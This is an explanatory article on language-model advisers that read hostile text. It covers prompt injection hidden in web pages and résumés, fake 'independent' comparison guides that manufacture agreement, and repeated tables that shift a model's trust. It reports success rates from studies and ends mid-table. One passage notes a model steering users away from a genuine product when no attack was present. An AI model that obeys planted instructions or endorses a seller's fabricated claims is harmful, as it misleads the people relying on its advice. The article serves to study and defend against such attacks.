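# Language models as advisers in high-stakes decisions when their inputs may be written by adversaries

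## Language model advisers and the people who write what they read

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers this way. A language model acts as an adviser when it reads material and recommends a decision, such as which treatment to have, which pension fund to choose, how to reply to a landlord or which job candidates to shortlist. The decision maker is the person or body that receives the recommendation and acts on it. The operator is the organisation that sets up the adviser and gives it standing instructions.

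Neither the decision maker nor the operator writes most of what the adviser reads. Web pages, contracts, complaints and résumés come from other people, often people who stand to gain from a particular decision. Untrusted text is anything the adviser reads that neither of them wrote or vouched for. Much of it is honest. Hostile text is the part that somebody wrote to move the advice towards the writer's own aim and against the decision maker's interest.

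Many people now ask chatbots for health and legal advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% use them to learn about treatments. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that of 1,428 people in Britain with a recent legal dispute, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of those 233 relied on the chatbot alone, so nearly all of them had something to compare its answer with.

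### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose a patient with knee arthritis asks an adviser whether to choose an exercise programme, a steroid injection, or a course of injections that a private clinic sells for several thousand pounds.

The adviser's material can come from the patient, who might upload a scan report or a doctor's letter, or from a search. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in early 2026 that 13% of the US public had uploaded personal medical information to a chatbot. To search, the adviser writes a query, a search engine returns a ranked list of results, and the adviser either searches again or answers. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test around this loop in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Each search result in the test has an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, when the software can fetch it, the text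 of the page. For roughly 30% of the ordinary results they stored, paywalls and blocks on automated copying left only the snippet. The adviser then has to rely on a couple of lines that the page's owner can often write.

Suppose the search returns ten pages for the patient. Eight come from hospitals, journals, a patients' charity and a newspaper. The clinic wrote the other two, a treatment page under its own name and a "comparison guide" on a separate site that does not name the clinic as its owner.

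Software then joins the operator's instructions, the patient's question and the ten pages into one sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label gives the message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool (OpenAI, 2025). When instructions conflict, the model should rank them in that order, with system first and tool last. Retrieved pages get the tool label, which gives the clinic's pages the least authority of anything in the sequence, but the label is itself only a few tokens in that same sequence.

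The model then produces its answer one token at a time. Write s for the operator's instructions, q for the patient's question and d1 to d10 for the pages. Each new token comes from a probability distribution of the form

P(next token | s, q, d1, …, d10, answer so far).

Everything to the right of the bar can change the probabilities, and commands have no separate slot. The patient sees a paragraph or two recommending one treatment, with some reasons and perhaps some links, but doesn't see the ten pages unless they follow those links.

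### Why instructions and material do not stay apart

Engineers have fixed this fault before in other systems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the fix, a redesign that became standard in the 1980s and moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

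The fix for SQL injection does not work for language models, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, but a language model only predicts the next token in a sequence. Developers try to add a distinction between "instruction" and "data" afterwards. David C therefore thinks they may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to limit the damage an attack can do.

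Developers train models to distinguish instructions from the material they read. OpenAI's "Chain of Command" gives each instruction an authority level, and its models learn to favour the higher level. Such training makes a model likely to treat a retrieved page as material to assess, but cannot guarantee it. The role labels that mark who is speaking are also a weaker signal than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

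These claims are about what can be guaranteed, and failures can still be rare in practice. When Chen and colleagues hid commands in the code of web pages, the commands worked in 0.3% of cases on average across thirteen models. But every model faced the same fixed text, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the text until it works, is harder to defend against.

Even if the adviser never mistook the material it read for commands, the patient would be only partly protected. The adviser searched for pages because their contents should affect its answer. If a hospital page reports that a treatment failed in a large trial, the adviser should change its recommendation. The clinic can therefore influence the recommendation through the claims on its own page, without including any commands.

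### Instruction, planted evidence and argument

Hostile text can reach the recommendation by three routes, and the clinic could try any of them.

A clinic could add text to its treatment page that human visitors can't see, instructing any AI system to recommend the clinic. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows hostile text as an instruction instead of assessing it as information. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the attack to a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who slips instructions into the conversation.

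The clinic could instead supply planted evidence, meaning false facts, false authority or false agreement, without any instructions. Its page might report a trial that nobody ran. The clinic might also present the comparison guide as the work of independent doctors who reached the same conclusion, so that one seller's claims appear to come from two sources. An adviser that ignores every command in these pages could still be misled, because the patient wants it to weigh what the pages report.

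The remaining way to influence the model is to argue without adding new facts. Every statement in the clinic's pages might be true and already appear in the other eight, so a fact check would find no errors. But the clinic dwells on the rare complications of steroids, mentions its own price only briefly, and describes its injections as the choice of people who take their health seriously.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten résumés of equal quality for an IT support job, with a single sentence added to one of them. The sentence either praised the candidate without adding any qualification or ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. (The paper calls both sentences prompt injection, but only the order fits the narrower sense above.) With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise lifted the résumé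 by 4.2 places on average and the order by 4.1, so praise worked about as well as a command. With GPT-4o-mini, praise lifted it by only 0.6 places and the order by 2.4. Almost any nudge will settle a ranking of equal résumés, which inflates these effects, and GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can resist one kind of influence and remain open to another.

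Real attacks also mix the routes. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones now look more like social engineering (the tricks fraudsters use on office staff) than like plain commands. Such an attack might be a plausible business email with a background story, a claim of authorisation and a request, all in an ordinary tone. Detecting this kind of text is close to detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context to do it.

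### Who writes hostile text, and what they control

Some people can expect a language model adviser to read what they write, such as job applicants whose employer uses one to screen every résumé. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes an analysis of 200,000 real résumés from a hiring platform. At least 1% contained hidden instructions to the screening system, and the researchers say the practice is growing fast. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) warns employers that an employee could embed instructions in a workplace complaint to influence how an AI system characterises the allegations. A party to a lawsuit could do the same in documents it hands over, as could a scientist whose manuscript goes to a reviewer who relies on a language model.

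These writers control every word of their document, including words that a human reader will not notice, but little else. An applicant can normally submit only one résumé, and it has their name on it, so anyone who finds a hidden instruction knows who is responsible.

Unlike applicants, sellers and states first have to get their pages into the search results. Chen and colleagues assume that such an attacker can publish pages on the open web, choose their titles, snippets and contents, and aim them at a cluster of related questions. They also assume that the attacker cannot alter the search engine's ranking method, does not own government or university sites or Wikipedia, and cannot see the adviser's instructions, reasoning or memory. But the attacker can publish under as many names as it likes, so it can create false agreement between sources, which an applicant with one résumé cannot do.

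The description fits the clinic well but a state less well. A government that wants foreign readers to see its version of a war or a product recall owns official sites, can pay for hundreds of others, and can wait years for them to gain standing.

A writer with a motive may still be honest. The clinic's page may be the only place that gives the correct price of its injections or lists the patients who should not have them. An adviser that discards everything a seller writes will lose this information. Dismissing honest and useful information as hostile is a false rejection.

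### Retrieved, obeyed, endorsed

When people say that an attack on an adviser "worked", they can mean any of three events. The first is retrieval, in which the clinic's guide appears among the ten results, though it may have no effect at all. The second is that the adviser carries out a command in the guide, such as adding a link to the end of its answer. The third is endorsement, in which the adviser presents a hostile writer's claim to the decision maker as its own recommendation, for example by telling the patient that the clinic's injections are the best choice. Chen and colleagues, who built their study around endorsement, point out that these events can occur separately. An adviser can reject the command in a page and still repeat the invented trial beside it.

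Endorsement matters most to the patient because it removes the signs that a claim comes from a seller. A claim on a clinic's website appears beside the clinic's logo and a booking button, but in the adviser's answer it appears in a neutral voice, among true statements, with no sign of the clinic's interest.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the adviser gives the answer the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues tested thirteen models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with six attack variants per question, or 264 attacked cases per model. Another language model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's product. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

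The 31.4% rate of corrupted recommendations applies only when hostile pages appear in the search results, which the test guarantees. If such pages turned up in one search out of twenty (a number chosen only for the arithmetic), the chance of a corrupted recommendation in ordinary use would be 0.05 × 0.314, or about 1.6%. The adviser always reads a résumé or a complaint, so no such reduction applies to those.

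The yes-or-no verdict also leaves out partial effects. Chen and colleagues compared each answer with the answer to the same question without an attack, and scored how far it had moved towards the attacker's claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Their most elaborate attack combined a fake authority with other pages citing it. In 15% of the cases where this attack failed, the answer still moved by at least 0.3. Such an answer might give a patient a list of three reasonable options that includes the clinic's injections only because of the attack.

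A low rate of endorsing attackers' products does not by itself show good judgement, since an adviser that recommends nothing would endorse none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the attackers' products, but in a smaller test on software add-ons it steered users away from OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no attack.

### Sifting and convincing

An endorsement harms the patient only if the patient acts on it, so the adviser's ability to convince also matters. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, February 2026) describes an adviser that has to sift a large amount of content, some of it well-meant and some malicious, and then convince a user to take a specific action. Sifting requires vigilance, the ability to judge which information to use and which to discard, given who wrote it and why. Convincing requires persuasion, which for an adviser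 means turning the evidence into a case that the user will accept.

The patient needs an adviser that is both vigilant and persuasive. If it is vigilant but unpersuasive, it sees through the comparison guide but explains why so weakly that the clinic's brochure remains more convincing. A persuasive adviser that isn't vigilant is worse, because it accepts the clinic's claim, fits it to the patient's age, symptoms and worries, and argues for it more effectively than the clinic could have.

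Early evidence suggests that a model good at making a case is not necessarily good at seeing through one. Robinson and colleagues found the two abilities separable in a puzzle game. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to talk each other out of money, and found that skill at persuading correlated only weakly (0.33) with skill at resisting. Playing these games is quite different from reading ten web pages about a knee. But the later version of the study by Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) moved to online shopping, web browsing and code review, and malicious suggestions misled all six frontier models tested. How well an adviser argues is therefore poor evidence of how carefully it has assessed what it read.

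## How much to believe a writer who has motives

An adviser that reads the clinic's two pages has to decide how much they should change its recommendation. Judging whether it decided well requires a standard that does not depend on how any particular language model behaves. Psychologists and economists worked on such a standard for human speakers and listeners for decades, and most of it also applies to language models.

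### Competence and motive

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms, which it calls epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from other people. People need them because a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best by saying whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false.

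Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people don't fear collisions because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

A reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information on the subject, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this particular audience. The clinic is highly competent, since it knows more about its injections than a patients' charity does, but its motives are suspect. A neighbour who swears by the injections means well but knows almost nothing about how other patients fared. Both qualities vary with the topic and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she has one to sell. A single trust score for each website would be too crude, because the clinic may deserve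 trust about its opening hours but very little about how its injections compare with exercise.

A reader can also check the content of a message against what they already know, which sometimes makes trust unnecessary. If someone proves a theorem, their character is irrelevant because the premises support the conclusion. An adviser can check the clinic's arithmetic in the same way, but it cannot tell by reasoning alone whether forty patients really improved last spring. For claims like that, it has to consider who is making them.

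Checking the content also fails when a writer misleads by leaving out facts. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Only a reader who asks what the investigator stands to gain will wonder about the other patients.

### When a message should count for nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. "Our injections are the best choice for active people" is an example.

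Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) explains when to believe a message from someone who has a motive. In their example, Sally is looking for work and knows whether her ability is high or low. Her prospective employer, Rayco, thinks the two equally likely. Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally wants the same, because a job beyond her ability would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can take her word. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way. Rayco then learns nothing from the claim and should decide as if she had not spoken.

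The clinic is in Sally's second position. It earns money from a booking whether or not the injections suit the patient, so it would publish the same recommendation either way. Evidence that is equally likely whether the injections are a good or a poor choice should not change the odds that they are a good one. The adviser should therefore rely on its other sources. It should not rate the injections lower because the clinic promotes them, since a seller's enthusiasm is not evidence that the product fails.

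In the MIT notes *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) describes two situations in which cheap talk can carry no information in any equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone). In one, the sender's gain is exactly the receiver's loss. In the other, the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender, like the clinic, always prefers the same one.

Most writers have a milder bias. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a biased sender who knows some quantity and found that, in equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges it falls in. Wolitzky works through a case in which the quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by an amount b. With b = 0.1, the sender can credibly convey at most whether the quantity is below or above 0.3. The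 receiver then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A sender whose true value is 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. Reporting the lower range honestly gives an estimate 0.15 too low, while exaggerating gives one 0.35 too high, so the sender stays honest. The dividing point is 0.5 − 2b, so once b reaches 0.25 the lower range disappears and the sender conveys nothing.

If a hospital department slightly prefers its own procedure, a reader can still believe its report that the procedure "works well" or "works poorly". A claim that the procedure succeeds 74% of the time and a rival procedure 71% is too precise to believe from a biased source.

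Even a seller who cares only about making a sale can be informative on some questions. In another of Wolitzky's examples, such a seller has two goods and tells the buyer which is better. The seller has no reason to lie about that, and the honest report raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. So a clinic that earns the same from two kinds of injection may give reliable advice on which one suits an arthritic knee, and still give useless advice on whether to have an injection at all.

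Some statements are also riskier to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Most web pages fall somewhere between. A patient will discover a false price at the reception desk, and a regulator could investigate an invented trial. These risks are some reason to believe the clinic's signed page, but hardly any reason to believe the anonymous comparison guide, whose owner can abandon it.

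### One writer or three

An adviser often cannot tell an honest writer from a self-interested one. Suppose that a product is good with probability 0.5. A share h of writers are honest and recommend it only if it is good, while the rest recommend it regardless. If the product is good, every writer recommends it. If it is bad, a randomly chosen writer recommends it with probability 1 − h. Bayes' rule, which compares how well each possibility predicts the evidence, then gives

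P(good | one recommendation) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − h)) = 1 / (2 − h).

If half of writers are honest, one recommendation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If a tenth are honest, it raises the probability to only 0.53.

The recommendation is also evidence about its writer. If half of writers are honest, learning that this one recommends the product lowers the chance that he or she is honest from a half to a third, because self-interested writers recommend it more often. A writer who advises against the product must be honest in this set-up, since self-interested writers never do so. That is a reason to take seriously the clinic's list of patients who should not have its injections, although real sellers know about this effect and may admit a small fault to make a large claim more believable.

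Now suppose three writers recommend the product independently, and half of all writers are honest. If the product is bad, all three must be self-interested, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The probability that the product is good rises to 1 / 1.125, or 0.89. But if one author wrote all three pages, a bad product gets all three recommendations whenever that author is self-interested, which has probability 0.5. The second and third pages then add no evidence, and the probability that the product is good stays at 0.67.

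An adviser that mistakes one author for three will therefore assign a probability of 0.89 when it should assign 0.67. The error grows with the number of pages. If one author wrote ten pages under ten names, the adviser would reach 0.999, although the right answer would still be 0.67. If the adviser thinks it equally likely that the three pages have one author or three, it should assign 0.76. Its conclusion depends heavily on provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and who could have changed it.

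The example makes honest writers look more reliable than they are, because they make mistakes and copy from each other. Five honest articles that all rely on one press release should count more like one recommendation than five.

### The rational model

The example has only two types of writer, which is too few, and it ignores how much a writer stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, built a model in which both the type of writer and the size of the gain vary by degree. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, later compared language models against it. Both papers use the terms "speaker" and "listener", which here mean the clinic and whoever reads its page.

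The model starts from what the speaker wants:

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here a is an action open to the listener, such as booking the injections. R_L(a) is the listener's reward from that action, and R_S(a) is the speaker's. λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if it cares only about itself to 1 if it cares only about the listener.

Next, the speaker chooses an utterance u, meaning something to say:

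P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) ∝ exp( β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u) )

P_S is the probability that the speaker says u, and A is the set of actions the listener could take. π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes words at face value, chooses action a after hearing u. The sum over all actions in A gives the joint reward the speaker can expect from saying u. β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance. At 0 the choice is random, and at high values the speaker nearly always picks the best one. exp turns the expected rewards into positive weights, and ∝ ("proportional to") means the weights still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

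A vigilant listener then reasons backwards from the utterance to the motives behind it:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

P_L(R_L | u) is the listener's belief, after hearing u, about how rewarding the recommended action would be. For each combination of the speaker's rewards (R_S), the listener's rewards (R_L) and the speaker's benevolence (λ), the listener multiplies the probability that the speaker would say u by the combination's prior probability, which comes from P(R_S), P(R_L) and P(λ). If the listener is unsure of R_S or λ, it sums the results over their possible values.

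Some numbers, chosen only for the arithmetic, show how the pieces interact. The patient is choosing between injections and exercise. Either is equally likely to be the better option, which brings the patient a reward of 1, while the worse option brings 0. A naive patient does whatever the speaker recommends, and β is 4. The speaker recommends the injections and earns either nothing or a reward of 1 from a booking. The patient's probability that the injections really are the better option should then be:

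| Speaker's benevolence | No payment for a booking | Payment for a booking |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The largely selfish speaker, when paid, recommends injections with probability 0.98 if they are better than exercise, because recommending them yields a joint reward of 1 and recommending exercise yields 0. If injections are worse, the joint rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, and the speaker still recommends injections with probability 0.88. Because the two probabilities are close, the patient learns little from the recommendation. Psychologists call this "explaining away", because the payment accounts for the recommendation whether or not the injections are any good. The payment lowers the selfish speaker's credibility by 0.20 and the benevolent speaker's by only 0.06.

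People reason much like this. Oktar and colleagues asked 626 US adults to judge a credit card, a house or a drug recommended by someone who was paid to recommend it. The recommenders ranged from strangers to close relations, and their payments varied. With three parameters fitted to the data, the model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. However, a cruder rule that subtracts the payment from the speaker's benevolence predicted those judgements about as well.

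A second study, with 555 people, distinguished the rational model from the crude rule by aligning the speaker's reward with the listener's. For example, the speaker and listener split the referral bonus, or a drug company paid doctors according to their past success with patients. A bigger payment should raise trust under these conditions, and it did. The rational model matched people's averages at 0.96 in all three settings, while the crude rule predicted the opposite effect. The researchers first excluded 83 people who had not understood that the rewards were aligned. An adviser that discounts everyone who earns money from a recommendation would make the crude rule's mistake.

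The model has limits as a standard for advisers. It accounts for a speaker's motives but not competence. It also assumes that the speaker is addressing a naive listener, whereas an adaptive attacker expects suspicion and plans for it. Its output is reliable only if the values of λ and R_S are accurate. The clinic's comparison guide distorts both values, because an adviser that believes the author is an independent doctor will assume high benevolence and no payment. Reasoning correctly from those assumptions, it would arrive at 0.95 in the table above.

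### Motives stated outright

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on language models released in 2024 and early 2025, which are now well behind the best available. The first experiment tested whether models distinguish a deliberate message from information that nobody meant to send. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. The first player gets easy pictures, and the second gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player receives either a tip that the first player chose to send, which may be a lie, or the first player's real answer, which the second has "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing second, shifted their estimates further towards spied answers than towards tips, as people do. They also gave more weight to the other player's number when the players shared their winnings than when they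 competed.

Asking the models to reason step by step made them more credulous. They then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions, while people moved 34% of the way for tips and 37% for spied answers. Some of this deference was sensible, because GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than a fifth of the time and the other player had an easier picture. But the result suggests that an adviser that thinks for longer won't necessarily be more careful about its sources.

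For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues adopted the credit card, house and drug scenarios. In the drug scenario, a doctor urges immediate treatment with a new drug and has received $0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 from its maker. The doctor is a stranger found online, a recommended doctor, a friend or the patient's mother. Each language model rated how good the drug was likely to be for all sixteen combinations of doctor and payment. In separate conversations, it also rated how much each doctor cared about the patient and how welcome each payment would be. The researchers fed these two sets of ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the language model's ratings of the drug.

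The average correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, scored lower, with 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's score depended heavily on its role. It scored 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the person receiving the recommendation and −0.14 when a user described the same situation and asked for its opinion. In the second role, which is an adviser's, its judgements bore almost no relation to who was speaking or what they earned. The o-series models also scored lower in that role, by about 0.1.

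These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that consistently applied absurd rules about whom to trust would still score well. The prompt also made the task easier by stating the exact payment and the relationship, so the model only had to use them.

### Motives left to be inferred

Writers of real pages seldom disclose what they earn, so the third experiment used 300 randomly chosen sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. GPT-4o first replaced the brand names with generic descriptions so that the models could not rely on prior information about a product. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B) then received each message with the video's title and the channel's description, and rated the product, the channel's concern for its viewers and the value of the deal to the channel.

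The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 across twelve combinations of model and prompt. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, particularly the channel's intentions and incentives. All twelve correlations rose, to between 0.03 and 0.31, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one condition was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the messages and zero for the longest quarter.

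The experiment supports only the conclusion that the models' opinions of the speaker had little effect on their opinions of the product, and that pointing them to the motive restored part of the link. The collapse in correlation doesn't show that the models believed the adverts. Nobody measured how good the products were, and a model that distrusted all 300 sponsors equally would also produce a correlation near zero. Every message was a paid promotion, so the motives varied far less than in a scenario where the payment runs from nothing to $10,000. Several of the reported correlations are zero to fourteen decimal places, which suggests that the ratings in those runs hardly varied.

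### Newer models

The shopping, browsing and code-review tests by Robinson and colleagues are closer to an adviser's real task, and they used newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5 had the right answer and was instructed to write suggestions that would either help or mislead the models being tested. Working alone, those models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful suggestions raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious ones lowered it by 40.6. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks. The tests also differ from ordinary browsing, since few web pages are written by someone who knows the right answer and tailors each lie to the reader. Still, the drop is large, and a model's score when working alone did not reliably predict how well it resisted malicious suggestions.

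The models could usually tell bad suggestions from good ones when asked, but often followed the bad ones if nobody asked. When the researchers had them rate suggested actions from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Wu's older models showed a similar pattern with the adverts.

The obvious remedy is to warn the model. A warning can work by helping the model tell good suggestions from bad, or only by making it reject more of both. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which examines how models respond when a user disputes their answer, uses signal detection theory to separate these effects. It distinguishes the model's confidence that the user is right, which should be higher when the user is right, from the criterion, which is the level of confidence at which the model gives in. Raising the criterion makes the model reject more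 manipulation, but also more honest correction.

Robinson and colleagues warned models that a suggestion might be helpful or manipulative, and told them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. The warning seems mostly to have raised the models' threshold for following any suggestion. Performance rose by 18.1 points when suggestions were malicious and fell by 15.6 when they were helpful. If all errors are equally harmful, such a warning helps overall only when more than 46% of suggestions are malicious. If one suggestion in twenty were malicious, the warning would add about 0.9 points and subtract 14.8, so it would be worthwhile only if following a bad suggestion did more than sixteen times as much harm as ignoring a good one.

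## How language models weigh sources that disagree

The clinic's two pages recommend its injections, and most of the other eight pages don't. A language model that reads all ten must decide whose claims to repeat, and hostile writers will imitate the features of a page that most influence that decision.

Researchers call a disagreement between documents a knowledge conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) report in *Whose Facts Win?* that earlier studies of these conflicts found that models favoured passages close to the question, claims that matched their training and claims that occurred often. Those studies left out who had made the claim.

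### The name above the text

Schuster and colleagues invented both the newspapers and the facts in their test, because results with real ones would be hard to interpret. The model may already know a real fact or have read a lot about a real newspaper. In the test, two tables might describe a fictional woman named Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model has to choose a date. The researchers built 7,440 of these conflicts and gave them to thirteen open-weight models (which anyone can download), all from 2024 or early 2025.

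Each conflict appears once without sources and once with a source named above each table. The source preference for that conflict is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A | …) is the probability that the model picks table A's answer, rescaled so that the two answers' probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If naming a civil registry above that table and a social media user above the other raises the probability to 0.62, SP is 0.12. The average SP over all conflicts is the model's preference for government sources over social media users, where "preference" means only this shift in probability. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any leaning towards a particular answer, and showing the tables in both orders offsets many models' tendency to favour one position.

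The thirteen models largely agreed. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and eleven models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model also preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", even if the source was a random username such as @GrantedMortal7505. This preference depended partly on the wording. When the researchers left the space blank instead, almost all models still favored institutions, but a username or personal name no longer reliably helped.

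All thirteen models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The same large numbers had no effect when the researchers labelled them as article IDs, so the models were responding to apparent popularity and not just to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

Such a ranking can be reasonable, since a civil registry is probably more reliable about a birth date than a stranger online. Schuster and colleagues decline to say which ranking models should have, and point out that lobbyists can capture institutions. The difficulty for an adviser is that the page's owner often writes the label that identifies the source. In this test, circulation figures influenced the models even though the models had no way to check them.

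Asking a model which sources it finds credible does not reliably predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues put direct questions about credibility to the same models, covering fifteen contrasts between sources, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated judgement favoured the same source as its behaviour did, but more strongly. In 38, it favoured the opposite source. For example, two models favoured young people over old people when choosing between tables but rated old people as more credible when asked.

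If two unlabelled tables disagree about when Sarah Kim was born, a model cannot tell which is right and should say so. Schuster and colleagues added that option in a further test. Seven of the thirteen models gave it less than 3% of the probability, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half. Naming the sources made only a marginal difference for most models. An adviser that behaves this way will give the patient a recommendation when it should report that the sources disagree.

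### Saying it twice

The ranking was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the strongest type of source, against social media users, the weakest, and gave the social media users extra support in three ways. The right-hand column shows how far the models' average preference moved.

| Support for the social media claim | New evidence it adds | Change in preference (percentage points) |
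|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | A second source | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | A second source | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | None | 30.0 |

The models responded far more to the amount of text than to the number of sources. Whenever the table appeared twice, all thirteen sided with social media against the government agency. An instruction to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. (Training works better, as a later section explains.)

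People show a similar effect, called the illusory truth effect, in which a claim seems truer the second time they hear it. Not all language models show it. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) gave four small models five simulated social media feeds that all contained the same statement. The models then rated that statement alongside three new ones. Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements as truer. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every measure, including how interesting they were, which suggests a response to familiarity in general. Repetition raised Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings slightly and had no effect on GPT-5-nano's.

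### Recognising the better source and using it

A source's track record is better evidence than its name. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use track records, with 500 invented scenarios and thirteen models, several of them recent. In one scenario, one observer reports that a reference binder is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. The text also lists eight earlier reports by each observer and whether later checks confirmed them. One observer was right seven times and the other four times. A second version swaps the two track records and changes nothing else.

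In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and which location the evidence supports. The swap effect is

P(lower | second observer has the better record) − P(lower | first observer has the better record)

where P(lower) is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the second observer's answer. An effect of 100 percentage points means that the model always changes sides with the track record, and 0 means that exchanging the records makes no overall difference.

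Zhang and colleagues do not mark either choice as correct, but a good adviser would probably side with the more reliable observer. The other observer is right half the time between two options, which is no better than guessing, so that report can be ignored. If nothing else in the scenario favours either side, the more reliable observer's answer has a 7/8 probability of being correct. A model that always picks the more probable answer would have a swap effect of 100.

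The figures below come from the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last column is from a different test and shows how much more often a model accepted two agreeing reports when they came from separate original records than when they came from the same one.

| Model | Recognises the better track record | Swap effect (points) | Independence effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
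| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

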